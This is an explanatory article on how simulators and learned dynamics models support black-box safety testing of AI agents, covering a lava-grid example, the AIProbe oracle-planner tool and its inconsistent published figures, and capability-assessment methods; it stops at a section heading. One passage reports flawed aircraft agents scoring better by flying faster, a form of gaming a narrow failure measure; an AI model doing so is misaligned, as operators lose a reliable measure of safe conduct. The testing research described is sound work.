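# Simulators and learned dynamics models in the safety testing of AI agents

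## Why does testing an agent call for a simulator?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing one action after another and observing the result of each. It may steer a warehouse robot, advise a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, or be a language model that sends email and edits files through software tools. Before people use an agent, testers try to find out how it behaves in the situations it could meet, especially those where a wrong action does harm. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call this work safety validation, the process of making sure that a system operates correctly and safely in its environment.

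Much of the testing takes place in a *simulator*, hand-written software that uses coded rules or the equations of physics to compute the result of an action. *Policy Validation* (Kochenderfer et al., 2022), a textbook chapter, recommends checking an agent's behaviour in simulation before deploying it. Where nobody has written a simulator, engineers can fit a *learned dynamics model* to recordings of how the environment responded to past actions. Both stand in for the real environment, so errors in either can lead testers to misjudge the agent.

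### A grid with lava

A toy problem is enough to fix the vocabulary. MiniGrid is an open-source package of small grid worlds for reinforcement learning, the training of agents by trial, error and reward. One of its tasks, as *LESSON* (2023) describes it, puts the goal in the opposite corner of a room, behind a vertical strip of deadly lava with one narrow opening. Take a version with five columns and five rows of tiles inside an outer wall:

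```
S . L . .
. . L . .
. . L . .
. . . . .
. . L . G
```

S marks the start, G the goal and L lava. Coordinates give the column, counted from the left, and then the row, counted from the top. The robot starts on tile (1, 1), facing east, and has to reach (5, 5). The only opening in the lava strip is at (3, 4).

A *state* describes what matters to the task at one moment. Here it consists of the robot's tile and heading, so 25 tiles and four headings give 100 states. In *Problem Formulation*, part of his textbook on planning, LaValle (2020) warns that including irrelevant detail can make an easy problem intractable. For example, someone planning a robot's route through France should leave out which light bulbs are on in China. Leaving out something relevant is just as bad, because without the robot's heading, no one could work out where "forward" leads.

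An *action* is one of the choices open to the agent. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) use lava grids of this kind in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, with three actions: turn left, turn right and move forward. The *transition function* takes a state and an action and returns the next state. LaValle writes it as $x' = f(x, u)$, where $x$ is the current state, $u$ the action and $x'$ the next state. In the grid, moving forward from (1, 1) facing east leads to (2, 1) facing east. Moving forward again leads into the lava at (3, 1), and the run ends in failure. Moving forward against the outer wall leaves the robot where it is.

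Outside toy problems, the same action can have different results, as when a wheel slips on a wet floor. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, therefore writes the transition as a probability distribution, $s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, e)$, where the probability of each next state $s_{t+1}$ depends on the current state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and the environment $e$. The agent may also have to act on an observation that shows less than the full state, such as a camera image that shows the front of a box but not what is behind it.

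A *configuration* is one setting of the environment's adjustable parameters. In the grid, the parameters are the positions of the lava tiles. For a walking robot, they might include the floor's friction. Moving the opening from row 4 to row 1 gives a new configuration, and so does filling the opening with lava.

An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In Zhu's general form, a policy takes the task and the whole history of observations and actions, and returns a probability for each possible action. A policy can also be as simple as this one for the grid: if the outer wall is directly ahead, turn right; otherwise, move forward.

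A *planner*, by contrast, is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a start state to a goal and returns them as a list. For the grid above, a good planner would return eleven actions: turn right, go forward three times, turn left, go forward four times, turn right, and go forward once.

A *rollout* is one run of a policy or plan in a simulator or learned model. It produces a *trajectory*, the recorded sequence of states or observations and the actions taken in them. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a paper on diagnosing agents' failures, writes a trajectory as $z = (o_0, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_T, o_T)$, where $o$ stands for observations and $a$ for actions. Recording a real run also produces a trajectory.

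### What the agent does, and what was possible

A tester wants to know what the agent does from a given start and whether any sequence of actions from there would have reached the goal safely. The agent can fail even when such a sequence exists, as the grid shows.

From (1, 1) the one-line policy moves the robot forward twice, and the second move puts it in the lava. The eleven-action plan reaches the goal from the same start, so the task was possible and the fault lies in the policy. If lava also fills the opening at (3, 4), the policy still fails on the second move, but no plan could reach the goal, because the robot can reach only the ten tiles (forty states) of the two left-hand columns without touching lava.

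Mehta and colleagues call a failure an *agent error* if some plan could have completed the task safely, and an *environment error* if no sequence of actions could have. The two need different remedies. A developer can retrain the policy to handle the first grid, but retraining can't get a robot through a solid strip of lava.

Reading the policy is not enough to tell what the agent will do. When the opening moves to row 1, the same line of code takes the robot along the top row, turns it at the wall and brings it down the right-hand side to the goal in nine actions. The code doesn't mention lava, so reading it doesn't reveal which layouts are deadly. A neural network's behavior is even harder to predict this way, since its "code" is a very large array of numbers. Reading a planner's list of actions is not enough either. The eleven actions that succeed with the opening in row 4 fail with the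 opening in row 1, because the seventh drives the robot into lava.

Each case lacks the transition function, which has to be applied repeatedly. The policy picks an action, the transition function computes the next state, and the policy picks its next action based on an observation of that state. Nobody knows whether the robot ends up on the goal or in the lava until this loop finishes.

Some unsafe requests can be caught without a simulator. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of telling a robot to pour bleach onto an electronic device, which a filter could block from the scene and the instruction alone. "Close the laptop" is a harmless request, but if a pair of scissors is lying on the keyboard, the robot could break the screen unless it moves them first, and only a rollout shows whether it does.

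What an agent does depends partly on chance, so testing it is a statistical problem. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) models the outcome of a run as $C = c(x, Z)$, where $x$ is the initial condition, $Z$ is all the randomness in the agent and environment, and $C$ is 1 for a catastrophic failure and 0 otherwise. Because the tester neither sees nor controls $Z$, a single good run from $x$ proves little. The tester needs to know what share of runs fail.

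One working plan is enough to prove that a task can be done safely, but proving that it can't means ruling out every sequence of actions. That is quick with forty states and can be impossible in practice with the states of a real kitchen.

### Why not run the trial for real?

A real-world trial needs no model of the world because the agent's actions have real consequences, but those consequences can be harmful. In one of the Gemini Robotics Team's simulated scenes, a robot is given the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand rests nearby, and the gripper touches the hand on its way to the block. To discover that behaviour on hardware, a tester would have to put a hand, or a convincing copy of one, within reach of a robot that might not be safe around hands. The risk would be greater if the gripper held a knife or scissors. The team judges hardware tests of safety to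 be often infeasible, and Corso and colleagues warn that real-world testing can be too dangerous while a system is still in development.

Testing an agent in the real world is expensive even when the task is harmless. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* attributes most of the expense of testing a neural network to running the agent in the world and paying people to supervise it; computing the network's choices costs little by comparison. Zhu points out another problem, which is that many real situations cannot be returned to identical initial conditions. This matters most when the tester asks whether another sequence of actions would have worked, because that question concerns the same starting conditions, which may no longer be available.

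Rare failures take many runs to find. If a policy fails in one run out of a thousand, the chance that $n$ independent runs all go well is $0.999^n$, so a tester needs 2,995 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At five minutes a run, including the time to put the room back in order, that is about 250 hours of robot time for one policy in one configuration. In a simulator, nobody has to tidy the room between runs, but the runs still take computing. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* reports that even in simulated environments that need fairly little computing, the simulation uses more of it than the agent's network does.

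### What a test asks of a simulator

Five operations cover what a tester needs.

- *Step.* The simulator takes one action and returns what the agent observes next. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement-learning environments, makes this method the only means of moving the simulation forward. The same interface can run a batch of identical environments side by side, which is how thousands of runs become affordable.

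- *Reset.* This starts a new run from an initial state. In the grid it puts the robot back on (1, 1), facing east. If the simulator draws random numbers, the tester also needs to fix them, or two policies that appear to face the same task may in fact face different ones.

- *Set or restore a state.* A planner that has just entered the lava needs to go back one action and try another. A tester who has seen a near miss may want to start again from the moment before it. Resetting leads only to an initial state, so without a way to save and restore, the program has to replay every earlier action. Replay brings back the same state only if the simulator is deterministic. Mehta and colleagues mention a popular two-legged walking task whose physics engine is not fully so.

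- *Vary the configuration.* A test in one layout says little about the next. In the grid, the tester moves the lava; *Black Box Safety Validation*, a Stanford post that accompanies the survey by Corso and colleagues, lists sensor noise, the behaviour of other agents and the weather. Testers also have to record which environment they ran. Gymnasium's convention is that any change to an environment's behaviour calls for a new version number.

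- *Report unsafe outcomes.* The reward that an environment pays out for training can hide them. According to *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019), MiniGrid pays $1 - 0.9 \times (\text{steps taken} / \text{maximum steps})$ for reaching the goal, and zero both for entering lava and for running out of time. A tester who reads only the reward cannot tell a destroyed robot from a slow one.

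An agent can also cause harm without ending the run. A robot may break a vase and still reach its goal, so testers have to check the whole trajectory against a written specification of what counts as failure. *ProbeAgent* provides each test with an environment, an instruction, a program that marks the trajectory as success or failure, and a reference solution. If the reference solution works, the tester knows before the agent starts that the task is possible.

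None of the five operations requires access to the simulator's source code. The planner in AIProbe, a testing tool by Mehta and colleagues, receives only the states that its actions lead to. Anything that can predict what happens next could in principle replace the simulator, including a model learned from data.

Mehta and colleagues assume a simulator is available, reasoning that most AI systems already train in one. Where there is none, a learned dynamics model can be used instead. Like a simulator, it takes a current state or observation and an action, and predicts the next state or observation. If a programmer codes a simulator so that lava ends the run, that rule holds in every layout, including those nobody has tried. But the programmer has to understand the environment well enough to code it, which Zhu notes is hard with varied objects, physical contact and people. A learned dynamics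 model learns from recorded trajectories, so it can cover a crumpled cloth or a pouring liquid for which nobody has written good equations, but its predictions depend on what those trajectories contain. If every recorded robot avoided the lava, the model has no examples of what lava does, and its prediction for a robot that steps into it is a guess.

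## How can a simulator separate an agent's fault from an impossible task?

When a run fails, a tester can tell an agent error from an environment error by giving the same task to a second, independent solver. This is a form of *differential testing*, in which software engineers give the same input to two or more independent programs and treat any disagreement between the outputs as a sign that one of the programs is wrong. AIProbe, a tool by Mehta and colleagues, applies this to agents. Its second solver is an *oracle planner*, which searches independently of the tested agent for any safe way to do the task.

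AIProbe treats the agent as a *black box*. The tester gives it a task and observes what it does, but needs no access to its policy, training or internal model. AIProbe runs both the agent and the planner's actions in a simulator, which Mehta and colleagues assume is available.

### Generating the tasks

The tester first writes an XML file that lists the attributes of the environment, the objects in it and the agent. Each attribute has a type, a current value, a permitted range and a flag that sets whether AIProbe may change the value. A range can depend on the value of another attribute. In the lava domain, for example, the environment is an $n \times n$ grid, with $n$ between 3 and 50, and the number of lava tiles is between 0 and $n^2$.

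Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Two parameters with 100 intervals each give 10,000 combinations, and five give ten billion. AIProbe instead uses *Latin hypercube sampling*, which divides each parameter's range into $b$ equal intervals, or bins, and draws samples so that each bin of every parameter is used once. With $b = 100$, 100 configurations range from the smallest grids to the largest and from almost no lava to almost all lava, and adding parameters doesn't increase that number. However, most combinations go untried. If an agent fails only when a particular grid-size bin is combined with a particular lava-count bin, a batch of 100 configurations has a 1 in 100 chance of including that pair.

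AIProbe then keeps the environment's attributes fixed and samples again to create tasks, each with a start state and a goal state. For a 5×5 grid with ten lava tiles, the positions of the lava and the robot's start and finish vary between tasks. This procedure doesn't guarantee that a task is possible. Since the lava count can be anywhere from zero to $n^2$, about half the tiles are lava on average, and many grids have no safe route.

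### Searching for a plan

The oracle planner can take the same actions as the agent but has no access to the agent's model or reward. It sends the simulator a sequence of actions and receives only the final state. The tester supplies a set of unsafe states, such as crashes, for the planner to avoid.

To decide how long a sequence to try, the planner estimates the distance to the goal. It takes each attribute that has to change, counts the bins between its current value and its goal value, and adds up the counts. Mehta and colleagues give the example of a 32×32 grid with 100 bins, where the robot is at $x = 32$, $y = 23$ and the goal at $x = 13$, $y = 2$:

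$$|100 - 41| + |72 - 7| = 59 + 65 = 124.$$

The planner therefore tries sequences of 124 actions. The goal is 19 columns and 21 rows away, so on an open floor the agent could reach it with forty forward moves and a few turns, which makes the estimate about three times too high.

The search then works like this:

1. Draw a random sequence of the estimated length and run it in the simulator.
2. If it ends at the goal, return the plan.
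3. If it ends in an unsafe state, backtrack one step and search from there.
4. If it ends anywhere else, estimate the distance again from the new state and repeat.
5. Try at most $N$ sequences from each state, and stop after $D$ rounds along any one path.

In the published pseudocode, the estimate sets the length of the sequences but does not rank them, so the planner explores more or less at random rather than toward the goal. Any plan that reaches the goal is good enough, however roundabout. If the planner finds no plan, AIProbe runs a breadth-first search, which tries every one-action plan, then every two-action plan and so on, to check that the task is impossible.

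In the lava domain, the final state is enough to judge whether a plan is safe, because lava ends the run. When harm doesn't end the run, as with the broken vase, a harmful plan would pass as safe unless the final state records the damage.

### Two verdicts on the lava grid

In the 5×5 grid from the previous section, the one-line policy drives the robot into the lava. With 100 bins, the planner estimates that getting from (1, 1) to (5, 5) takes 80 + 80 = 160 actions, though the task needs only eleven. Many of its random sequences end in lava, and it backs out and tries others. If one ends safely at (2, 4), the estimate from there is 60 + 20 = 80 actions, and the planner continues. If a later sequence goes through the opening and ends on the goal, a safe plan exists, so the verdict is agent error. A breadth-first search would reach the same verdict after examining at most 84 states, since the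 grid has 21 tiles without lava and the robot can face four ways on each.

If lava fills the opening, the policy fails as before. The planner's random search also fails, but that proves little because it tries only some of the possible action sequences. The breadth-first search checks all three actions from each of the forty states that the robot can safely reach, for a total of 120 transitions. All of them lead to lava or back to one of the forty states, so no safe plan exists and the verdict is environment error.

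AIProbe compares the agent and the planner only on whether they completed the task, so it misses differences in how safely agents fail. Mehta and colleagues point out that in a blocked grid, an agent with an accurate model gets stuck in a loop, while an agent whose model omits lava drives into it. Both failures count as environment errors because the task was impossible, even though only the second destroyed the robot. A tester who sets impossible tasks aside loses evidence about which agents stay safe when they can't succeed.

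AIProbe can also attribute a failure to the agent unfairly, because the planner can run into a hazard, go back and try another route, which the agent can't do. If the lava lay under an opaque cover, the planner would still find a way round it, and AIProbe would report an agent error even though the robot's sensors couldn't have detected the danger. Retraining the policy wouldn't help, because the robot would need a better sensor or the room would need a warning sign.

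### Five domains and deliberately flawed agents

Mehta and colleagues tested AIProbe in five domains. ACAS Xu is an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose agent can advise a weak or strong turn to either side, or report that there is no conflict. In Cooperative Navigation, three agents have to occupy three landmarks without bumping into each other. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot has to cross stumps, stairs and pits, and in Flappy Bird, a bird has to pass through gaps between pipes. The fifth domain is the lava grid. AIProbe generated 10,000 configuration-task pairs for each random seed, and results averaged over ten seeds differed little from those averaged over twenty.

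Each domain had a working *base agent* and three flawed versions of it. The first lacked information it needed: the distance to the other aircraft in ACAS Xu, the height of the pipes in Flappy Bird, and the presence of lava in the grid. The second had a reward that left something out, such as the penalty for collisions in Cooperative Navigation. The third had both flaws.

The planner had up to an hour and a half for each task. Mehta and colleagues then ran the agents on the tasks for which it had found a plan, and counted every failure as an agent error. These are the averages over ten seeds:

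| Domain | Plan found | Judged impossible | Errors: base agent | Missing information | Poor reward | Both flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 9,974.8 | 25.2 | 262.7 | 119.9 | 124.8 | 95.9 |
| Cooperative Navigation | 9,938.7 | 47.8 | 98.2 | 4,687.6 | 3,372.9 | 8,997.5 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375.4 | 932.8 | 268.3 | 832.9 | 776.0 | 675.1 |
| Lava | 3,185.0 | 6,815.0 | 0.0 | 2,137.8 | 2,137.8 | 2,137.8 |

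In three of the four domains, the flawed agents failed far more often than the base agent on tasks the planner could do. In Cooperative Navigation, the agents with both flaws failed nine in ten of the possible tasks, against one in a hundred for the base agents. This is good evidence that AIProbe detects serious flaws, but it doesn't show how often the verdicts are right, because the evaluation counts errors without checking individual verdicts against a known cause.

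The result is reversed in ACAS Xu, where the flawed agents made fewer than half as many errors as the base agent. Mehta and colleagues found in the logs that the faulty models let the aircraft fly faster and cover more distance, which took it out of danger. If so, a worse model can score better on a narrow definition of failure. An aircraft that avoids collisions by flying faster may be doing something else that its operators would object to.

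But the published figures for the base ACAS Xu agent are inconsistent. The researchers' comparison of AIProbe with other tools lists 53.7 *execution anomalies*, their term for undesirable behaviour of any kind. The table above lists 262.7 agent errors, which are only one kind of anomaly, and adding the 25.2 impossible tasks brings the total to 287.9. A third comparison lists 483.0 anomalies. The caption to the first count mentions averaging across different base models, which may explain part of the gap, but the researchers don't reconcile the three counts. The figures for the flawed ACAS Xu agents roughly match.

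The discrepancy affects the finding. If 53.7 is right and 25.2 of those anomalies come from impossible tasks, the base agent made about 28 errors and the flawed agents made three to four times as many, as one would expect. Until someone reruns the experiment, it is safer not to draw conclusions from ACAS Xu about whether flaws in a model help or hurt.

The lava figures for the third comparison contain a smaller discrepancy. The base agent and all three flawed agents have 6,815 anomalies each, which is the number of impossible tasks. But the flawed agents also failed about 2,138 possible tasks, so their totals should be near 8,953.

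### Counting failures against other tools

The two rival tools in the experiments, MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, are *fuzzers*, programs that look for failures by running a system on many varied inputs. Both repeatedly mutate a starting set of configurations, and each had twelve hours per seed. They count failures without checking whether the task was possible.

AIProbe found more distinct anomalies than the better fuzzer in four domains, from 1.6 times as many in Cooperative Navigation to 12 times as many in BipedalWalker. In the lava domain, CureFuzz found about 213,600 and AIProbe about 6,800, though AIProbe stopped at 10,000 tasks per seed and the fuzzers tried many more. CureFuzz also led in ACAS Xu when repeats are counted, by 268 to 53.7. Mehta and colleagues nevertheless claim in the preprint's abstract that AIProbe leads in both total and unique errors. In the version published in the AAAI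 Symposium Series in November 2025, they claim a lead in unique errors only, which fits the figures better.

Even that claim depends on which count is right. AIProbe leads in Flappy Bird if it found 7,992 anomalies, 7,277 of them distinct. But the comparison that reports 483.0 for ACAS Xu puts AIProbe's Flappy Bird total at 1,237.6, which would be lower than either fuzzer's.

The number of failures also depends heavily on how the tester picks the tasks. In another experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write 10,000 configurations in which the agent would probably fail. The base ACAS Xu agent then had 4,890 anomalies, compared with 483 on the tasks from Latin hypercube sampling, and the base Flappy Bird agent had 7,885, compared with 1,237.6. The agents were the same, so these counts don't show how often they would fail in use. To estimate that, the tester would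 have to sample configurations about as often as they occur where people will use the agent.

### When the search finds no plan

A search that finds no solution proves a task impossible only if it has covered every state that the agent could safely reach. This is feasible in the lava domain, where even a 50×50 grid has at most 10,000 combinations of tile and heading. It is much harder in Flappy Bird, where the bird either flaps or does nothing at each step, so there are $2^{60}$, or about a billion billion, sequences of sixty steps. Because the bird's height and speed can take so many values, few of these sequences lead back to a state that the search has already visited.

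Mehta and colleagues compared their planner with a plain breadth-first search, giving each thirty minutes per task:

| Domain | Search | Plan found | Judged impossible | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Breadth-first | 9,975 | 3 | 22 |
| | AIProbe | 9,977 | 22 | 1 |
| Cooperative Navigation | Breadth-first | 9,872 | 0 | 128 |
| | AIProbe | 9,939 | 34 | 27 |
| Flappy Bird | Breadth-first | 1,411 | 20 | 8,569 |
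| | AIProbe | 1,472 | 817 | 7,711 |
| Lava | Breadth-first | 3,062 | 6,938 | 0 |
| | AIProbe | 3,062 | 6,938 | 0 |

In the lava domain, the two searches agree completely. In the other domains, AIProbe's search finds slightly more plans and labels many more tasks impossible. It can do so quickly because it stops after a fixed number of random sequences, so it can miss a sequence that works. Breadth-first search is AIProbe's safeguard against wrongly labeling a task impossible, but in Flappy Bird it could have confirmed at most 20 of the 817 verdicts of impossibility within the time limit. All 817 tasks may be impossible, but the search results don't establish that.

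More time made little difference. At an hour and a half per task, about 7,700 of the 10,000 Flappy Bird searches still ended without an answer. AIProbe leaves these tasks out of its error counts, which is better than calling them impossible but biases the counts toward tasks that a random search can solve. An agent could fail every task that is possible but too difficult for the search, and the count of agent errors wouldn't change.

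A tester should also run the agent on every task, including those the planner gave up on, and treat each success as a plan. This takes little extra effort, and any task the agent completes must be possible, whatever the planner found. By the count used in the comparison with the fuzzers, the base Flappy Bird agent failed 7,992 of 10,000 tasks and so completed about 2,008, while the planner found plans for about 1,375. If both figures describe the same tasks, the agent completed at least 633 for which the planner had no plan.

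Another limit is that AIProbe's planner assumes the same actions from the same start always lead to the same place. BipedalWalker isn't fully deterministic, because tiny rounding errors accumulate in its physics engine. When the planner backtracks and tries a different step, it may no longer be continuing from the state it recorded, and a plan that worked in one run may fail in the next. Mehta and colleagues therefore counted failures in this domain but didn't attribute them to the agent or the task. The base agent failed 7,880 of 10,000 tasks, and each of the three flawed agents failed all 10,000.

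A tester may be able to attribute some of the failures without a planner. The base agent completed about 2,120 tasks, so at least those are possible. If the flawed agents faced the same tasks, their failures on them were their own fault, provided luck played only a small part. Where chance matters more, asking whether a working plan exists is too crude, and the tester has to ask how high a probability of success any policy could reach.

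### Questioning an agent in a simulator

AIProbe's verdicts on individual tasks don't describe what the agent can do in general or what conditions it needs. A research group at Arizona State University uses simulators to find that out. The group's first method, *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019), connects a black-box agent to a simulator, gives it a starting state and a list of instructions, and records how many instructions it carries out and the state it ends in. In a typical query, a truck and a package start at one location, and the agent is instructed to load the package, drive to another location and unload it.

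Their algorithm uses the answers to build a model that lists each action's *preconditions* (what must be true before the agent can take it) and *effects* (what changes afterwards). Users supply the statements the model can use, such as "the package is in the truck", and a program that checks whether each one is true in the simulator. Even with only two actions and five statements, there are $7^{10}$, or about 280 million, possible models, because each statement can relate to each action in seven ways.

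The algorithm therefore chooses its queries to rule out many models at once. For one statement and one action, it forms three partial models, in which the action requires the statement to be true, requires it to be false, or doesn't depend on it. It then looks for a plan for which two of these models predict different results, runs the plan in the simulator, and discards any partial model that predicted the wrong result, along with every complete model built on it. Verma and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges on the true model if the vocabulary and this simple form can express it.

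That first method works only if the agent's instructions are known. A later method, from Verma, Marpally and Srivastava's *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021), starts without a list of capabilities. It gives the agent random tasks, translates the recorded states into the user's vocabulary and treats each change as a candidate capability. In a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, one candidate is defeating the monster Ganon when the player stands next to him. The algorithm then tests each candidate by asking the agent to get from one specified state to another in its own way. Agents with a fixed policy needed more of these queries than agents that searched for a route, because the requested states often lay off the path their policy would take. When such an agent answers "no", it may only mean that its policy doesn't lead to the requested state.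 An oracle planner could determine whether some other sequence of actions would have reached it.

Both methods assume that an action always has the same effect. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) drops that assumption. Its method, QACE, has the agent follow a given policy several times from the same start and estimates the probability of each result from how often it occurs. In the paper's example of a café robot, an attempt to pick up an item succeeds with probability 0.7, drains the robot's charge with probability 0.2 and changes nothing with probability 0.1. If the robot can retry whenever nothing changed but has no way to recharge, its chance of eventually getting the item is $0.7 / (1 - 0.1)$, or about 78%. A failed pick-up can't clearly be blamed on either the agent or the environment, so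 a tester can only compare the robot's success rate with that 78%.

A model of an agent's abilities goes out of date when the agent changes. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) describes a rover that could collect rock samples with a half-charged battery but needs a full one after a software update. Mission planners who don't know about the update would plan trips on which the rover can't collect enough samples. The paper's method, DAAISy, starts from the old model and a short recording of the updated agent, works out which parts of the model may have changed, and queries the agent only about those. If the rover starts with half a charge and fails to take a sample, the old battery precondition no longer holds.

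Lost abilities are harder to detect than new ones, because a recording of successful actions doesn't show what the agent can no longer do. DAAISy looks for lost abilities by comparing plans. If the old model gives a shorter route between two states than the agent now takes, the agent has probably lost an ability. This works only if the agent always takes the shortest route it can, so DAAISy needs an agent that its operators can switch into an "optimal" planning mode, which many trained policies lack.

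In six standard planning problems, Nayyar and colleagues changed the model at random and recorded ten actions of the updated agent. With half the model changed, DAAISy needed 61 queries on the rover problem to reach the accuracy that the 2019 algorithm reached with 316. On the smallest problem, it needed 6.5 queries, compared with 15. However, DAAISy can miss a change that leaves no sign in the recorded actions, whereas the older algorithm always recovers the complete model if left to finish. With more than half the model changed, DAAISy's accuracy was at least 70% in five of the six problems.

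None of these methods requires the agent's source code or the weights of its neural network. They differ in what else they need:

| Method | What the agent has to do | What the tester supplies besides a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| AIProbe | Attempt a task from a given start | Adjustable parameters, the agent's actions, a set of unsafe states |
| Agent interrogation (2019) | Carry out a given list of instructions | Names of the instructions, a vocabulary with a check for each statement |
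| Capability discovery (2021) | Try to get from one given state to another | A vocabulary with a check for each statement |
| QACE | Follow a given policy several times | Names of the capabilities, a vocabulary with a check for each statement |
| DAAISy | Carry out given instructions; plan optimally if the tester wants to detect lost abilities | The old model and a short recording of the updated agent |

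The rover also shows why a tester might want both kinds of result. Suppose it starts a task with half a charge and can't recharge. AIProbe's planner has the same actions as the rover, so if the simulator includes the update, the planner can't collect the sample either, and AIProbe reports an environment error. This is technically correct because no sequence of the available actions would have worked. But the cause is a change to the rover's software, which a capability model would reveal.

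AIProbe's results last longer in other respects. If a developer retrains a policy without changing the set of actions available to the agent, every plan the planner has found remains valid, and only the agent's runs need repeating. A capability model may need revising after any update. More recently, *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) extends such models to black-box systems whose abilities are harder to list in advance, such as foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Its method generates test tasks with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising branches of a decision tree by sampling.

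Nearly all of this work assumes that a simulator is available, though the stated reason has changed over time. In 2019 Verma and colleagues wrote that developers already design and test AI systems with compatible simulators. Nayyar and colleagues call the assumption common because most AI systems use simulators for "design, testing, and verification". Mehta and colleagues repeat that sentence almost word for word, but replace those three purposes with "training". None of them cites evidence for these claims. QACE is a partial exception, since Verma and colleagues note that it can query the agent in the real world instead of a simulator when safety isn't at stake.

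## Can the simulator an agent was trained in be used to test it?

Mehta and colleagues assume that testers have a simulator because most AI systems already train in one. The argument works only if the agent did train in a simulator, the tester can obtain that simulator, it supports the operations the test needs, and it is accurate in the situations that determine whether the agent is safe. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

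### Agents that never trained in a simulator

Reinforcement learning usually depends on simulation, because learning by trial and error takes far more attempts than a real machine can make. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) trained nine agents to navigate to a given point in unfamiliar rooms, using Habitat, a simulator of building interiors. Each agent practised for 500 million steps. On the researchers' real robot, one attempt of at most 200 steps took about six minutes, so the same practice would have taken at least 28 years.

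Game-playing agents fit the assumption even better. Flappy Bird exists only as software, so the agent trains in the same program it will later play, and testing it there leaves no gap between simulation and reality.

Many robot policies learn from people instead. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* describes how the Gemini Robotics On-Device policy learned from real demonstrations, which operators gave over twelve months by remotely controlling a fleet of two-armed ALOHA 2 robots. This kind of training gives developers many recordings but doesn't require a simulator. Language-model agents are a mixed case, since they learn largely from text but may also practise with tools in software environments.

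Testers can still build a simulator after an agent has been trained without one. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* for several policies that had learned from recordings of real robots. Their suite of simulated environments, SIMPLER, includes tasks such as picking up a drink can and opening a drawer. Testing this way is difficult because simulated images are out of distribution for a policy trained on real camera images. One of the tested policies, Octo-Base, never succeeded when the simulated robot arm had its original colours, but succeeded in 29.3% of runs with one of the arm textures that the researchers had matched to real video.

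A tester who saw only the zero result might have blamed the policy for a flaw in the simulator's textures. Octo-Base was also sensitive to the real arm's appearance, but only real trials could show that. When the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance dropped more than that of RT-1-X, another policy, as the simulated runs had suggested.

### What an outside auditor would need

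A developer who trained an agent in simulation already has the simulator, but an outside auditor may not have access to it. AIProbe's black-box approach looks well suited to outside audits, but it needs a simulator, and a company that keeps an agent's policy secret has similar reasons to keep the training environment secret.

Even a public simulator needs the right settings. Earlier experiments in Habitat represented the agent as a cylinder 10 cm in radius and 1.5 m tall, but the robot that Kadian and colleagues used was 17.5 cm in radius and 61 cm tall. With the old settings, the simulated agent could pass through a 30 cm gap where the real robot would get stuck, and it would hit a table that the real robot could pass under. An auditor therefore needs to know which settings the developer used and whether they match the machine that people will use.

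SIMPLER shows how much an outsider can do with public materials. Anyone can install it with Python's standard package manager, and on a consumer graphics card, one environment runs about seven times faster than a real trial. However, it covers only two robot set-ups and mostly rigid objects. To extend it to a new robot or task, an auditor would need a file describing the robot's joints, 3D models of the objects, and recordings of real movements for tuning the simulated motors. The most laborious part for the researchers was building the cabinet with its moving drawers by hand.

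They also had help from Google DeepMind, where several of them worked. They thank two other people there for clarifying details of the Google Robot's controller. An auditor without the developer's cooperation would have had to work out those details from recordings or guess them.

### Saving and restoring a state

Reinforcement learning needs only the step and reset operations, so a simulator that worked well for training may not let an oracle planner return to an earlier state.

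*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao et al., 2026) replaced a planner's learned model with the actual simulator to find out how many of the planner's failures came from the model's wrong predictions. Each time the planner chose its next 25 actions, it tried 300 candidate sequences in each of 30 rounds. All 9,000 sequences had to start from the current state of the run, so the researchers needed a way to copy that state into a second simulator.

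In a task where a point moves between two rooms, the researchers copied the positions of the point and its target, along with the settings for the walls and doorway. For a robot arm moving a cube, they copied the full data structure of MuJoCo, the physics engine. Neither approach worked for PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. Setting the positions of the pusher and block doesn't restore the internal state of the *physics solver*, the part of the engine that computes forces and motion. Many solvers keep the contact forces from the last step as a starting point for the next. The researchers had to reset the second simulator and replay every action since the start of the run.

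Replay takes more computation as the run goes on. A PushT run could last 200 actions, with a new plan every 25. If the program replays the history for each candidate plan, then with one candidate per round, the eight rounds of planning simulate 200 candidate actions and replay $0 + 25 + 50 + \dots + 175 = 700$ earlier ones. The search therefore needs 4.5 times as many simulated steps as it would without replay. You et al. used a third of their test cases and one random seed instead of three because querying the simulator took so much computation.

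A tester who didn't know about the solver might just set the positions and continue. The planner would then search from a state slightly different from the agent's, and a plan that appeared safe might end in a collision when run from the beginning. Testers can guard against this by rerunning every complete plan from a reset before accepting it as proof that the task is possible. This catches plans that fail, but it doesn't find working plans that the planner missed.

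The PushT results also show that a search can fail even when the goal is reachable. Each goal came from the same recorded episode as its start, so the episode itself contained a way to get there. Yet with exact predictions from the simulator and 200 steps to use, the better of the two planning methods reached only 36 of 100 goals that lay 100 steps ahead.

### Where simulators depart from reality

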